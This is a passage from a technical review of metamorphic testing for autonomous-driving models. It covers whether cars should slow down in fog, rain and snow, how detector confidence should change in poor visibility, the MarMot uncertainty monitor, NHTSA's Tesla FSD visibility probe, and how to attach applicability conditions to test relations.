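Deng and colleagues also asked whether drivers would regard the violations as mistakes. They recruited 64 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded those with less than a year's driving experience. Participants saw an original image, an edited one and VGG16's predictions for both. They rated the new prediction from 1 (unreasonable) to 7 (reasonable) without knowing whether it broke a rule. The sample contained 345 image pairs.

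If the rules describe good driving, violations should have received low ratings, but most did not. The median rating was 6 for violations of the pedestrian, sign and lane-line rules. Violations of the night rule averaged 5, on the reasonable side of the midpoint, and those of the tree rule averaged 4, which is neutral.

The paper nevertheless concludes that the raters consistently considered violations potential errors. As evidence, it states that pairs that obeyed the rules had a lower average rating than pairs that broke them. On the paper's scale, this would mean that the raters found the violations *more* reasonable. The sentence may have the comparison backwards, but the ratings for the individual rules don't support the conclusion either.

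The study also had few violations of some rules to judge, because VGG16 seldom broke them. Only 5.36 percent of the sampled pairs for the pedestrian rules were violations, which would be 3 pairs out of 56. Deng and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance. For the night rule, about 35 percent of the pairs were violations, and the drivers did rate those lower than the others. They seem to have mildly preferred that a car slow down at night, but not to have thought it wrong to keep the same speed.

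Their tolerance doesn't show that the unchanged speeds were safe. McCann and Fontaine found that nearly all the drivers they measured in thick fog were going too fast to stop within the distance they could see, and people with the same habits might well approve of a model that drove the same way.

### InterFuser in rain and darkness

A simulator can show whether a car slows down, which is stronger evidence than a speed predicted from one photograph. In *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases for Autonomous Driving*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested InterFuser, an end-to-end system that uses cameras and lidar, in the CARLA simulator. Their tool, CoCoMEGA, runs a scenario, changes it and runs it again. It keeps one collection of scenarios and another of changes, and repeatedly recombines and alters the most promising members of each to find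 more serious violations.

The relations combine the two repairs. Speed must fall by at least 20 percent when day becomes night, sunshine becomes rain, or a pedestrian or vehicle appears. Steering must change by no more than one degree when fog thickens or the weather changes between sunny and rainy.

CoCoMEGA found violations of the speed rules in all ten of its runs, but neither it nor two simpler search methods found any violation of the weather rules for steering. Yousefizadeh and colleagues suggest that InterFuser may be particularly good at handling changes in weather. However, a system that did not respond to weather at all would also steer the same way in rain and break the speed rules.

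The published results don show which explanation is right, because they give no separate rates for rain and night, and one test could combine several changes, such as nightfall and a pedestrian. Three safety experts rated how strongly they agreed that the 50 most severe violations posed safety risks, and each expert's average score was between 4.1 and 4.5 out of 5. But these were the worst cases found by a search for bad cases, and the ratings don't isolate the effect of the weather.

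CoCoMEGA's speed comparison is also slightly biased against the car. The two runs can get out of step, so the tool pairs moments in one with moments in the other, within a limited time window, to make the speeds as similar as possible. This can hide some of the car's slowing. Comparing speeds at the same places on the road would avoid this.

According to CARLA's documentation, weather settings affect only the colour camera and leave the road's grip and the lidar unchanged, so nothing in the simulated world makes a 20 percent slowdown in rain necessary. *SceneFactory* (2026) describes a simulator in which a film of water reduces the tyres' grip. A tester using it could check whether a car that failed to slow also failed to stop in time.

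Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) followed up with *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*. They used the same simulator to compare the original InterFuser with a version they had retrained on additional data. Their new tool, CoCoMagic, searches for the largest differences in how badly the two versions break a relation. It keeps CoCoMEGA's speed rules but drops the weather rules for steering.

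In one test, the car crosses a junction in clear weather. CoCoMagic then adds a pedestrian on the crossing and makes it rain. The original version of the driving system slows down and stops at a safe distance, while the retrained version keeps its speed and passes close to the pedestrian. Failing to stop is a serious fault, but the pedestrian alone was reason enough to stop, so the test shows little about how either version responds to rain.

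Across all the search methods in the study, 1,967 of 2,573 tests showed a difference between the versions. The searches were designed to find differences, so the proportion doesn't show how often the versions would differ in ordinary driving.

Comparing versions removes some false alarms. If a rule requires an unnecessary slowdown and both versions violate it equally, the difference is zero and CoCoMagic reports nothing. But if retraining had stopped the car from braking needlessly in light rain, the improvement would look like a new fault.

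### Whether newer models slow down

In *Safe2Drive*, Sahu, Panda and colleagues (2026) tested two more recent systems in CARLA on 100 routes with roadworks, jaywalkers and hidden pedestrians. The routes were set on clear days, at foggy dusk or on stormy nights. One system, LEAD, learned from a teacher that slowed down at night and in heavy rain. The other, SimLingo, uses only cameras and is built on a vision-language model.

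In one stormy-night scenario, a child runs across the road. SimLingo hit the child at 35.9 km/h, 0.65 seconds after the child came into view. If it held that speed, it covered about 6.5 m in that time. Stopping from 35.9 km/h takes about 7.1 m on a dry road, even with instant braking at 7 m/s², so only a lower approach speed could have prevented the collision. LEAD approached more slowly and had 1.2 seconds to react, but it alternated between braking and accelerating and hit the child at 20.7 km/h.

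LEAD's lower speed is what its training should produce, but this is a single scenario, and LEAD also has lidar and radar. Sahu and colleagues don't give the approach speed of either for the same scene on a clear day, so the result doesn't show whether the storm slowed either system down.

LEAD got stuck on 13 of 33 routes in fog, compared with 11 of 34 on clear days and 9 of 33 on stormy nights. Sahu and colleagues interpret this as hesitation in moderate visibility, but a difference of two routes between fog and clear days is too small to show that. The route totals also add up to 100, which suggests that each route ran in only one kind of weather, so the foggy routes may have been harder. A directional test would run the same route in fog and in clear weather and compare the speeds.

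### How much slowing is enough

A 20 percent minimum is easy to apply, but the slowdown a car needs depends on how fast it was going and how well it can brake. The safe speeds for a 50 m view, about 65 km/h on a dry road and 54 km/h on a wet one, give these minimums:

| Speed in clear air | Slowdown needed, dry road | Slowdown needed, wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 70 km/h | 7% | 23% |
| 90 km/h | 28% | 40% |
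| 110 km/h | 41% | 51% |

A car that slows from 90 to 72 km/h satisfies the 20 percent rule but can't stop in time on either road, while a car that slows from 70 to 63 km/h on the dry road breaks the rule but can stop in time.

Human behaviour doesn't provide a better percentage. In the FHWA figures, average freeway speed falls by 3 to 16 percent in heavy rain, so typical drivers would fail a rule that required a 20 percent reduction. *SceneFactory* cites a study by Ahmed and Ghasemzadeh in which rain made drivers 23 to 29 percent more likely to reduce their speed, which implies that many drivers don't slow down for rain at all.

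Several speeds can be acceptable in the same scene. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that valid responses to a scene differ mostly in speed and less in path, and presents a planner whose speed users can adjust while it runs. A tester would have to keep that setting the same in both runs, or the comparison might measure the user's preference instead of the planner's response to fog.

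Requiring a minimum fall in speed can at least rule out falls that are only noise. *AutoMT* does this by requiring the speed to drop below the lower edge of a band based on the speed's variance.

If the tester knows the sight distance and the grip, as they often can in a simulator, they can calculate the safe speed with the stopping formula. They can then compare the car's speed in fog with that limit and don't need the clear run. The directional relation is most useful for recorded images, where nobody has measured those quantities.

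### Gaps and sideways clearance

Inequalities also suit margins, but none of RMT's seven rules or CoCoMEGA's thirteen relations covers the gap to the car ahead or the space left beside a cyclist. A tester could require the gap to the car ahead, measured in seconds, to be longer in rain than in dry weather.

A rule about the gap can also accept correct driving that a rule about speed would reject. Suppose a car is following another at a steady 72 km/h with a two-second gap, which is 40 m. In rain it should drop back to four seconds, or 80 m. If it does this over a minute, its average speed for that minute falls by only 2.4 km/h, or about 3 percent, and then it returns to 72 km/h. A rule requiring a 20 percent drop in speed would report a fault, even though the car had done what the Highway Code recommends. The gap rule would pass it, provided the car ahead behaves the same way in both runs.

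A tester could similarly require the car to leave at least as much room beside a cyclist in rain as in dry weather. Requiring more room would wrongly fail a car that already moves over as far as the road allows in dry weather.

### Why a model that always crawls can pass

A directional relation compares two speeds and takes no account of whether either is sensible. All four of these cars pass a 20 percent rule on a dry rural road where 90 km/h is a suitable speed in clear air:

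| Clear air | Fog, 50 m view | Fall | Quality of the driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 km/h | 65 km/h | 28% | Good |
| 140 km/h | 98 km/h | 30% | Too fast in both |
| 90 km/h | 20 km/h | 78% | Brakes far more than the view requires |
| 25 km/h | 18 km/h | 28% | Obstructs traffic even on a clear road |

A car that drove at exactly 25 km/h in both conditions would fail the strict form of the relation but pass the weaker form, which only forbids speeding up.

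Setting a maximum slowdown as well as a minimum would catch the third car. Some of the relations that CoCoMEGA borrowed from earlier work specify such a range, although the experiments applied only the minimum. No range of percentages can catch the second and fourth cars, because their speeds fall by about the same proportion as the good driver's.

To catch them, the tester has to check the speed itself in at least one of the runs. The clear run is easier to judge. For recorded images, the tester can compare the model's speed with the human driver's speed on that road. Human speeds are a poor standard in fog, but on a clear day they at least show how fast the road can normally be driven, and the tester can exclude drivers who exceeded the speed limit.

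In a simulator, a benchmark's efficiency score can help identify a car that drives slowly in all conditions. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes one such benchmark, Bench2Drive, which uses 220 CARLA routes and also scores success, comfort and overall driving. The tester should take the efficiency score from clear-weather runs, because in fog it could penalise a car for slowing down correctly.

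## Whether confidence should fall when the view gets worse

When the view gets worse, a detector's confidence usually falls across a large set of pictures, but it doesn't fall for plenty of individual ones. Neither "confidence stays the same" nor "confidence falls" therefore works as a rule for a single pair of images. Speed is different, because a tester can say in advance which way it should move, since fog never makes a higher speed safe.

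### Confidence and calibration

An object detector gives each box it draws a score between 0 and 1, which is its confidence that the box contains the object named in the label. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of how detectors perform in unfamiliar conditions, calls a detector calibrated when these scores match how often it is right. For example, about nine in ten detections with a score of 0.9 should be correct. A single detection is either right or wrong, so it can't show whether 0.9 was the right score.

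The usual measure is expected calibration error. The tester sorts the detections into bins by score and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share that were correct. If n_b of the N detections fall into bin b, then

error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

A perfectly calibrated detector scores 0. The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so the score doesn't show whether the detector's confidence was too high or too low.

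Many detectors are poorly calibrated even in good conditions. *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection* (2023) found calibration errors both on images like those in the training data and on images from new conditions.

### Why unchanged confidence can be wrong

Suppose 95 percent of a detector's detections are correct in clear air, but only 70 percent are correct in fog. If its average confidence is 0.95 in both conditions, it is overconfident by 0.25 in fog. A planner that relied on this score would be set up for about 50 errors in 1,000 foggy detections, but there would be 300.

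A test that requires unchanged confidence passes this detector but fails a better one that lowers its average confidence to 0.70. A detector should report the same class and position for a lorry in fog (see the earlier discussion of detectors), but it can be right to report them with less confidence.

### Why confidence need not fall on every image

A large lorry 15 m ahead is still obvious when fog cuts visibility to 50 m. If a detector gives it a confidence of 0.98 in both the clear and the foggy picture, that is not an error. Darkness can make some things, such as a lit traffic light, easier to detect.

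Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 detections in the example are of near vehicles and 600 are of distant ones. One detector adjusts its confidence to suit each group, while another gives every detection in fog the same score:

| Detections | Right in clear air | Right in fog | Confidence in fog, adjusted | Confidence in fog, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 near | 98% | 98% | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| 600 distant | 93% | 51% | 0.51 | 0.70 |
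| All 1,000 | 95% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A rule that confidence must fall on every image would count the adjusted detector's results on the 400 near vehicles as faults. It would pass the uniform detector, even though that detector is underconfident by 0.28 about near vehicles and overconfident by 0.19 about distant ones.

The uniform detector also looks perfect if the tester checks only the overall average. Real detectors are similarly uneven. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) found that calibration error depends heavily on a box's position in the image, growing towards the edges, and also varies with the box's size. A tester should therefore group detections by size or distance as well as by weather.

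### Checking confidence over groups of images

The rule that holds in these examples compares average confidence with measured accuracy over a group. For all distant vehicles in fog, for example, the average confidence must be within 0.05 of the share of detections that were correct. In the table, the adjusted detector meets this requirement for both groups and the uniform detector meets it for neither.

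A tester can also turn this into a metamorphic relation by requiring average confidence to fall as much as accuracy does between clear and foggy images. For distant vehicles, both should fall by about 0.42. This isolates the effect of the fog, but a detector that is overconfident by the same amount in both conditions would still pass, so the relation can't replace the direct check.

Both versions need labels showing which detections were right. If the tester adds fog to photographs that already have labels, those labels carry over, but somebody has to label the objects in photographs of real fog. Measuring an accuracy of 70 percent to within 5 points takes about 320 independent detections per group, and more if they come from neighbouring frames. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* points out that common methods of correcting confidence scores assume labelled examples from the same conditions,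 and that correction is difficult without them. Metamorphic testing usually has the advantage of not needing labels, and most of that advantage is lost when testing confidence.

Calibration also covers only the objects that a detector reports, so the tester has to count missed objects separately. If the detector in the example missed every distant vehicle in fog and reported only the near ones at 0.98, it would be perfectly calibrated, and its average confidence would have gone up.

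### Detectors in real bad weather

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on clear daytime images, then tested them on the fog, rain, snow and night pictures in ACDC, a collection that Sakaridis and colleagues gathered in Switzerland. Accuracy fell by as much as 63 percent at night. One detector, DETR, kept only 69 percent of its clear-weather accuracy on average across the four conditions. The accuracy measure also penalises missed objects, so these losses don't show how far confidence should have fallen. Mahin and colleagues checked calibration separately and found that the three YOLO models' confidence scores best matched how often the models were right.

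A tester therefore can't assume that a score of 0.9 means the same thing from two different detectors. Accuracy fell less for cars than for buses, which is a reason to group detections by class too. The weather may not have caused all of the loss, because the clear pictures came from a different collection. Labelled clear pictures from the same Swiss routes would help separate the effect of the weather from that of the new location.

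### How lower confidence should reach the planner

Lower confidence can make driving worse if the rest of the system doesn't take it into account. Suppose the planner receives only detections that score at least 0.5, and the detector gives a pedestrian 0.9 in clear air but 0.4 in fog. The lower score may be well calibrated, but the planner never receives the detection, so the car keeps its speed. If an overconfident detector had still given the pedestrian 0.9 in fog, the car would have slowed down.

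In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set the cut-off for a detector called YOLOv8x on clear days so that it would miss no more than 20 percent of objects on average. With the same cut-off, it missed 28 to 36 percent at night. Lower cut-offs for night brought the misses back within the limit, but the detector then reported between 43 and 117 objects per image that weren't there. On a smaller collection of bad-weather pictures, there were far fewer false detections, at 1.6 to 6.2 per image.

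No car can brake hard for 117 imaginary objects. Taylor and colleagues propose choosing the cut-off by weighing the two kinds of error. Let p be the calibrated probability that a detection is real, and suppose that missing a real object is λ times as costly as reporting a false one. Discarding the detection then has an expected cost of λp, and keeping it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The system should keep it when

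p ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

A cut-off of 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1, which treats a missed pedestrian as no worse than a needless slowdown. If λ is 9, the cut-off drops to 0.1 and the planner still takes the pedestrian at 0.4 into account. Taylor and colleagues have described how they will test this rule but have not yet reported results.

The planner can also adjust its response to how doubtful a detection is. It can slow gently for a possible pedestrian and brake harder if the next few images confirm that somebody is there. If a cyclist's position is uncertain by half a metre, the planner can plan for 2 m of clearance instead of 1.5 m.

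These responses apply only to objects that the detector has reported. A road that appears empty has no confidence score, so the planner also needs an estimate of the distance at which the detector would reliably find a stopped lorry. The safe speed depends on that distance. If fog cuts it from 200 m to 50 m, the car from the earlier example should slow from 90 to about 65 km/h on a dry road, even if the detector assigns 98 percent confidence to everything it reports.

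In some conditions the system should stop the car or hand over to a human driver. A handover takes time, and at 90 km/h the car covers those 50 m in two seconds. A warning that comes only when the lorry appears is too late to be much use, so the system has to warn the driver when the view shrinks.

### MarMot: inconsistent steering as a sign of doubt

Steering networks such as DAVE-2 return a steering command without a confidence score. In *MARMOT*, Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023) estimated the networks' uncertainty by checking metamorphic relations while the vehicle was driving. Their monitor, MarMot, works in four steps.

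1. The network computes a steering command from the camera image, and the vehicle follows it.
2. The monitor makes an altered copy of the image and runs the same network on it. The vehicle ignores this second command.
3. The monitor measures how far the two commands are from satisfying the relation. A mirrored image should reverse the steering, so if the network steers 10 degrees left for the original and 7 degrees right for the mirrored copy, the score is 3.
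4. It combines the scores from the last ten images, giving recent ones more weight, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. In the experiments, the threshold was 10 percent above the highest value from seven normal laps.

Besides mirroring, Ayerdi and colleagues tried four alterations that should leave the steering unchanged. They darkened the image, blurred it, added noise, and applied what they call increased contrast, which actually sets every pixel's colour saturation to the same low value. They kept each change mild enough for the network to drive correctly on the altered images in normal conditions.

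They tested MarMot on recordings from a small rover that followed a track marked with coloured tape at up to 0.4 m/s. They disturbed the rover in three ways: with image filters, including fog; with physical changes such as covering the tape or shining a torch; and by using networks that they had deliberately trained badly. Some recordings ended with the rover leaving the track. In others, with milder disturbances, it completed a lap. These are the shares of recordings in which the mirror relation raised an alarm:

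| Recordings | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal laps | 0% | 10% |
| Image filter, rover left the track | 35% | 65% |
| Image filter, rover stayed on | 50% | 8% |
| Physical change, rover left the track | 44% | 56% |
| Physical change, rover stayed on | 22% | 44% |
| Badly trained network, rover left the track | 100% | 100% |
| Badly trained network, rover stayed on | 53% | 23% |

MarMot was good at detecting a bad network but much less reliable when the camera image got worse. On the first circuit, it raised alarms more often for harmless filters than for harmful ones. This may be partly because the harmless recordings lasted about 20 seconds, which gave the monitor longer to raise an alarm, while disturbances that drove the rover off the circuit did so after about seven seconds on average.

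Ayerdi and colleagues also tested MarMot on DAVE-2 in a simulator, where rain, fog, snow or a changing time of day made the car leave the road 65 times. The mirror relation warned of 54 percent of these departures, while the best version of SelfOracle, an earlier monitor, warned of all of them. SelfOracle measures how badly a second network reconstructs the camera image, which indicates how unfamiliar the image is, and does not use the steering. On 180 departures caused by faulty networks, MarMot's saturation change warned of 88 percent and SelfOracle warned of 79 percent. Inconsistent steering therefore seems to be a better sign of a faulty network than of bad weather, at least in the simulator.

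A network can also be consistently wrong. If it detects nothing in thick fog and steers straight ahead, it also steers straight ahead for the mirrored copy of the image, so its uncertainty score is zero.

All the monitors did much worse in the rover tests when Ayerdi and colleagues required a warning one or two seconds before an image filter caused the rover to leave the track. They list slowing, stopping and handing over to a person as possible responses to an alarm. Since the researchers ran the monitors on recordings, the experiments don't show whether any of these responses would have kept the rover on the track.

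### What a violation means when the output should change

MarMot mostly avoids the objection to invariance tests, even in fog. DeepTest compares a clear picture with a foggy copy. When the car is driving in real fog, MarMot compares a foggy picture with a mirrored or slightly darker copy of it. Both pictures contain the fog, so the monitor doesn't require the car to steer as it would in sunshine. MarMot's relations also concern lane keeping, where a slightly darker picture shouldn't change the steering.

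Suppose a monitor instead compared the speed a network chooses for a night-time image with the speed it chooses for a darkened copy. If less of the road is visible in the copy, a good network should choose a lower speed for it. The monitor would count the difference as uncertainty, even though the network had responded correctly to both images. A network insensitive to the darkening would choose the same speed for both and get an uncertainty score near zero, so the monitor would detect no problem.

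Ayerdi and colleagues acknowledge that the network's output may be right for the real image and wrong only for the altered copy. They argue that the wrong output is still a sign of uncertainty if the system ought to handle the copy. That is reasonable when the correct output is the same for both images. But if the alteration changes the correct output, both outputs can be right, and the score measures only how strongly the network responds to the alteration.

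A monitor for speed could instead use a directional relation and raise an alarm if the network chose a *higher* speed for the darkened copy. It could also use mirroring, since flipping a foggy image doesn't change how much the fog hides. That would work best on empty roads, because in the mirrored copy all the traffic drives on the wrong side.

### Adding an uncertainty threshold to a relation

The digital twin framework of Zhang and colleagues, whose snow relation required nearly unchanged steering, also limits uncertainty. A pair of images satisfies the relation only if the outputs match closely enough and the uncertainty of the output for the altered image does not exceed a threshold.

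The word "and" matters here. A tester could instead write the rule as "*if* the uncertainty is low, the outputs must match". The two rules treat an uncertain model quite differently:

| Model's behaviour when snow is added | "Same steering and low uncertainty" | "If uncertainty is low, same steering" |
|---|---|---|
| Same steering, low uncertainty | satisfied | satisfied |
| Same steering, high uncertainty | violated | not tested |
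| Different steering, low uncertainty | violated | violated |
| Different steering, high uncertainty | violated | not tested |

Zhang and colleagues use violations as crash warnings. The "and" version suits that purpose, since high uncertainty is a good reason to warn someone. As a test of whether the model is faulty, it has the same defect as requiring unchanged confidence, because it would fail a model that steers correctly through snow with appropriately lower confidence.

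The "if" version doesn't penalise justified uncertainty, but a model that always reports high uncertainty could go entirely untested. Testers who use this version should report how many pairs they did not test, and check on labelled images whether the uncertainty was justified.

The published results don't show whether the threshold helped, because Zhang and colleagues compare relations with different image changes but don't compare any relation with and without the threshold. They also don't explain how they calculated DAVE-2's uncertainty.

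### Tesla's warnings in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-based driver-assistance system, recognises when it can't see well enough and warns the driver in time. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) cites four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust and covers about 2.4 million vehicles. In one of the crashes, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. *Fog, dust, and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (Krisher, 2024) reports that this happened in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023.

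NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. According to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, the agency has to take this step before it can pursue a recall. The investigation now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, and NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists six more incidents that may be related.

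The agency also became more specific about the problem. In 2024 it described a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility, and by 2026 it described a failure of Tesla's "degradation detection system", the software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and alert the driver. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA says, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes of this kind, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

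These are a regulator's concerns, and NHTSA still calls the defect "alleged". Tesla began developing an update to the detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Its own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed. According to NHTSA, Tesla said publicly in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera data, which it calls direct photon counting, eliminates the effect of glare. Krisher reports that Tesla has repeatedly said FSD can't drive the car by itself and drivers must be ready to intervene. NHTSA notes in a separate investigation that Tesla classes FSD as partial automation that requires a fully attentive driver.

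An attentive driver can often see the fog or glare but may not know that the cameras have stopped detecting the car ahead, so the alert matters even when a person is responsible for the driving.

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asks what confidence value triggers each alert, how long the system takes to recognise reduced visibility, how much time passes between an alert and the handover, and whether the car slows down before handing over. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether some of Tesla's public claims are accurate, including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

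In one request, NHTSA asks Tesla for details of every change it has made since April 2023 to reduce needless braking or slowing in poor visibility, including any effect on how often the system misses real hazards. This is the same trade-off that Taylor and colleagues measured. NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to reply.

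## Attaching conditions to a relation

A rule that cars must slow down in fog is right for a car doing 90 km/h with 50 m of visibility but wrong for one doing 30 km/h. The tester can keep the rule and state when it applies.

### Applicability conditions

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Datamorphic Testing*, write a metamorphic relation in two halves:

V(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R(x₁, …, xₙ, P(x₁), …, P(xₙ))

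Here x₁ to xₙ are the inputs, and P(x₁) to P(xₙ) are the program's outputs for them. V is the applicability condition, which concerns only the inputs. R is the correctness condition, which can concern inputs and outputs. Whenever V is true, R must also be true. When V is false, the relation requires nothing, so the tester learns nothing from those inputs.

For the sine function, the relation becomes (x + y = π) ⇒ sin x = sin y. Two random numbers almost never add up to π, and Zhu and colleagues list finding inputs that satisfy V as one of the two main difficulties with metamorphic relations, along with finding relations that expose faults. They calculate the second input from the first, as y = π − x, so that the condition is always true.

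They also attach a condition to the alteration itself. In their experiments on face recognition, adding glasses to a photograph shouldn't change whom the software recognises. But they rule out that alteration for automated passport gates, where travellers have to take their glasses off. For self-driving software, a similar mistake would be adding snow to a picture taken inside a road tunnel.

A tester who constructs the follow-up case by adding fog knows that the second picture contains fog, but whether the car was going too fast for the fog depends on the original drive.

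### How *AutoMT* writes and matches its relations

*AutoMT* writes each relation as a sentence with three parts. "Given" names the type of road, "When" the alteration, and "Then" the expected behaviour. For example, given that the car is approaching a junction, when the tool adds a red light, then the car should slow down. The tool checks for four behaviours: slowing down, turning left, turning right, and keeping the current speed and steering.

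Its developers selected 38 traffic rules from Germany and 72 from California. The rest is automatic:

1. Three language models (ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-8B) turn each rule into candidate relations.
2. ChatGPT-4o answers three yes-or-no questions about each candidate, such as whether its parts are consistent with each other. The candidate with the fewest "no" answers goes into a database.
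3. ChatGPT-4o looks at a recorded drive and describes the time of day, weather, road type and nearby objects. The recording supplies the car's actual speed and steering.
4. ChatGPT-4o picks the relation that best fits this description, with a preference for those it has used least.
5. Image-editing software makes the alteration, and a video generator turns the edited picture into a short clip.

The recordings were 217 one-second clips from Germany and 167 from California. Three automatic checks then discarded follow-up clips if the type of road had changed, the relation made no sense, or the alteration wasn't visible. Only 41 percent of the German clips and 48 percent of the Californian ones passed all three, mainly because the image software often failed to make the requested change.

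The developers tested six models that predict speed and steering. Four work from single images: Epoch, VGG16, ResNet101 and NVIDIA's PilotNet. The other two, CNN-LSTM and CNN3D, take in several frames at once. For comparison, the developers also ran nine relations that people had written for earlier studies. These are the shares of follow-up clips that broke a relation:

| Model | Germany, *AutoMT* | Germany, nine earlier relations | California, *AutoMT* | California, nine earlier relations |
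|---|---|---|---|---|
| PilotNet | 19.1% | 13.1% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Epoch | 9.1% | 4.9% | 14.5% | 10.7% |
| ResNet101 | 25.7% | 11.4% | 21.7% | 15.7% |
| VGG16 | 27.8% | 16.2% | 17.0% | 15.9% |
| CNN-LSTM | 16.7% | 12.5% | 12.7% | 10.1% |
| CNN3D | 18.2% | 16.3% | 11.6% | 8.9% |

*AutoMT* produced more violations in every comparison. It also made 46 kinds of alteration, including dust storms and collisions, compared with nine for the earlier relations. But a wrong relation produces violations too, so the higher counts don't show that it found more faults.

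### The speed limit sign

Three specialists in metamorphic testing compared every relation with the traffic rule it came from. They agreed or strongly agreed that the relation matched the rule in 93.3 percent of ratings for Germany and 94.4 percent for California. Their agreement with each other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.94 for the Californian relations but only 0.42 for the German ones. The developers suggest that unfamiliar signs and ambiguous translations may explain the lower figure.

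A relation can match a rule's wording fairly well and still be false for some good drivers. One German rule forbids driving faster than the posted limit. *AutoMT* turned this into a requirement that the car slow down whenever a 50 km/h sign appears. One specialist strongly disagreed, because a car already below the limit has no need to slow. The speed-sign rule in RMT, the earlier tool that turned English sentences into tests, has the same defect.

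A Californian relation failed in a similar way. It required a car to keep its current speed when a green light appears, which is wrong if the car is standing still.

The developers reply that the matching step deals with this, because it selects only scenes in which the car is above the limit or already moving. That is the right place for the condition, but *AutoMT* never writes it down. A stored relation has entries for the road type, the alteration, the expected behaviour and the number of uses, but not for speed. ChatGPT-4o is told only that the car's speed and steering "should match" the relation, so it has to infer that a relation about a 50 km/h sign needs a scene in which the car is going faster than 50 km/h. About a tenth of the German clips failed the check on whether the relation made sense, and the developers attribute such failures to relations that are valid only under certain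 conditions.

The tester could write the condition explicitly: if the car was doing more than 50 km/h, it must now do 50 or less. This version is also rightly stricter, because it fails a car that slows from 80 to 70 km/h but is still breaking the law.

### What 15 drivers thought of the violations

The developers then showed 118 randomly chosen pairs of clips to 15 licensed drivers. The drivers judged whether the model's speed or steering in the altered clip was reasonable, given what had changed. These are the results as shares of all cases:

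| | Drivers saw a problem | Drivers saw no problem |
|---|---|---|
| Relation violated | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| Relation satisfied | 19.0% | 36.9% |

The drivers' judgements matched the relations' results in 66.2 percent of cases. Violations made up 44.1 percent of all cases and false positives 14.8 percent, so the drivers rejected about a third of the violations. The relations also missed about two-fifths of what the drivers considered problems.

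With these proportions, chance would produce agreement in about half the cases, so the observed 66.2 percent is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The drivers are not a very reliable standard, because their agreement with each other was only fair, at 0.25 on the scale above.

One of the missed problems involved an added red light. The model slowed down, which satisfied the relation, but the drivers expected it to stop, so "slow down" was too weak a requirement. The developers say that models of this kind rarely predict a speed of zero because of biases in their training data.

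### Snow at an unchanged speed

In one of the false positives, *AutoMT* added snow and the model kept its speed. The relation required it to slow down, but the drivers thought the conditions were good enough to keep the same speed. The developers attribute the difference to driving habits and still say that cars should, in principle, slow down in snow.

As with the ratings in the RMT study, the drivers' approval is weak evidence that the speed was safe. But a violation of the relation is no better evidence that the speed was unsafe, because the relation doesn't account for the car's speed, how far the car can see or whether the snow has settled on the road.

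If settled snow reduces braking to 2 m/s² and the car can see 100 m ahead, the safe speed is about 62 km/h. A car doing 80 km/h must slow down, but one doing 40 km/h needs only about 48 m to stop, so it can keep its speed on a straight, empty road. The relation therefore wrongly requires the slower car to change its driving, which is the opposite of the error in blanket invariance.

### Conditions from the operational design domain

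Developers of driving systems already write down conditions of this kind when they define a system's operational design domain, the set of road, weather, light and traffic conditions in which it is designed to work. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, describes a domain as a list of statements, each about one attribute. In his example, the road must be a motorway, there must be no pedestrians, and the speed must stay below 60 km/h. The domain is specific to a particular vehicle and changes if the vehicle's sensors change.

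One statement can also depend on another. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard for describing these domains, gives the example of a system with a maximum speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. ASAM, an association that sets standards for automotive testing tools, gives a similar example in its concept paper for the OpenODD language, where a car is limited to 80 km/h normally and 40 km/h in heavy fog. ASAM (2025) has since released version 1.0 of OpenODD, which lets test software read such statements directly.

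ISO's example gives the tester a conditional rule that doesn't require measuring grip or visibility. If a car does 60 km/h on a dry road and the tester adds rain, its speed must fall to 40 km/h or less. A car already doing 35 km/h can keep its speed. But one limit for all rain or all heavy fog is crude. At 40 km/h, a car needs about 32 m to stop on a wet road, so that limit is too high if fog cuts the view to 20 m. ISO also lets the manufacturer set the boundaries of the domain, and the manufacturer could set them badly.

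*AI-Augmented Metamorphic Testing for Comprehensive Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique, 2025) proposes applying a relation only when the original and altered images both lie inside the domain. This avoids testing in snow a car that wasn't designed for it. But unchanged behaviour can still be wrong when both images are inside the domain. ISO's example includes both dry and rainy roads in the domain but permits 60 km/h only on the dry ones.

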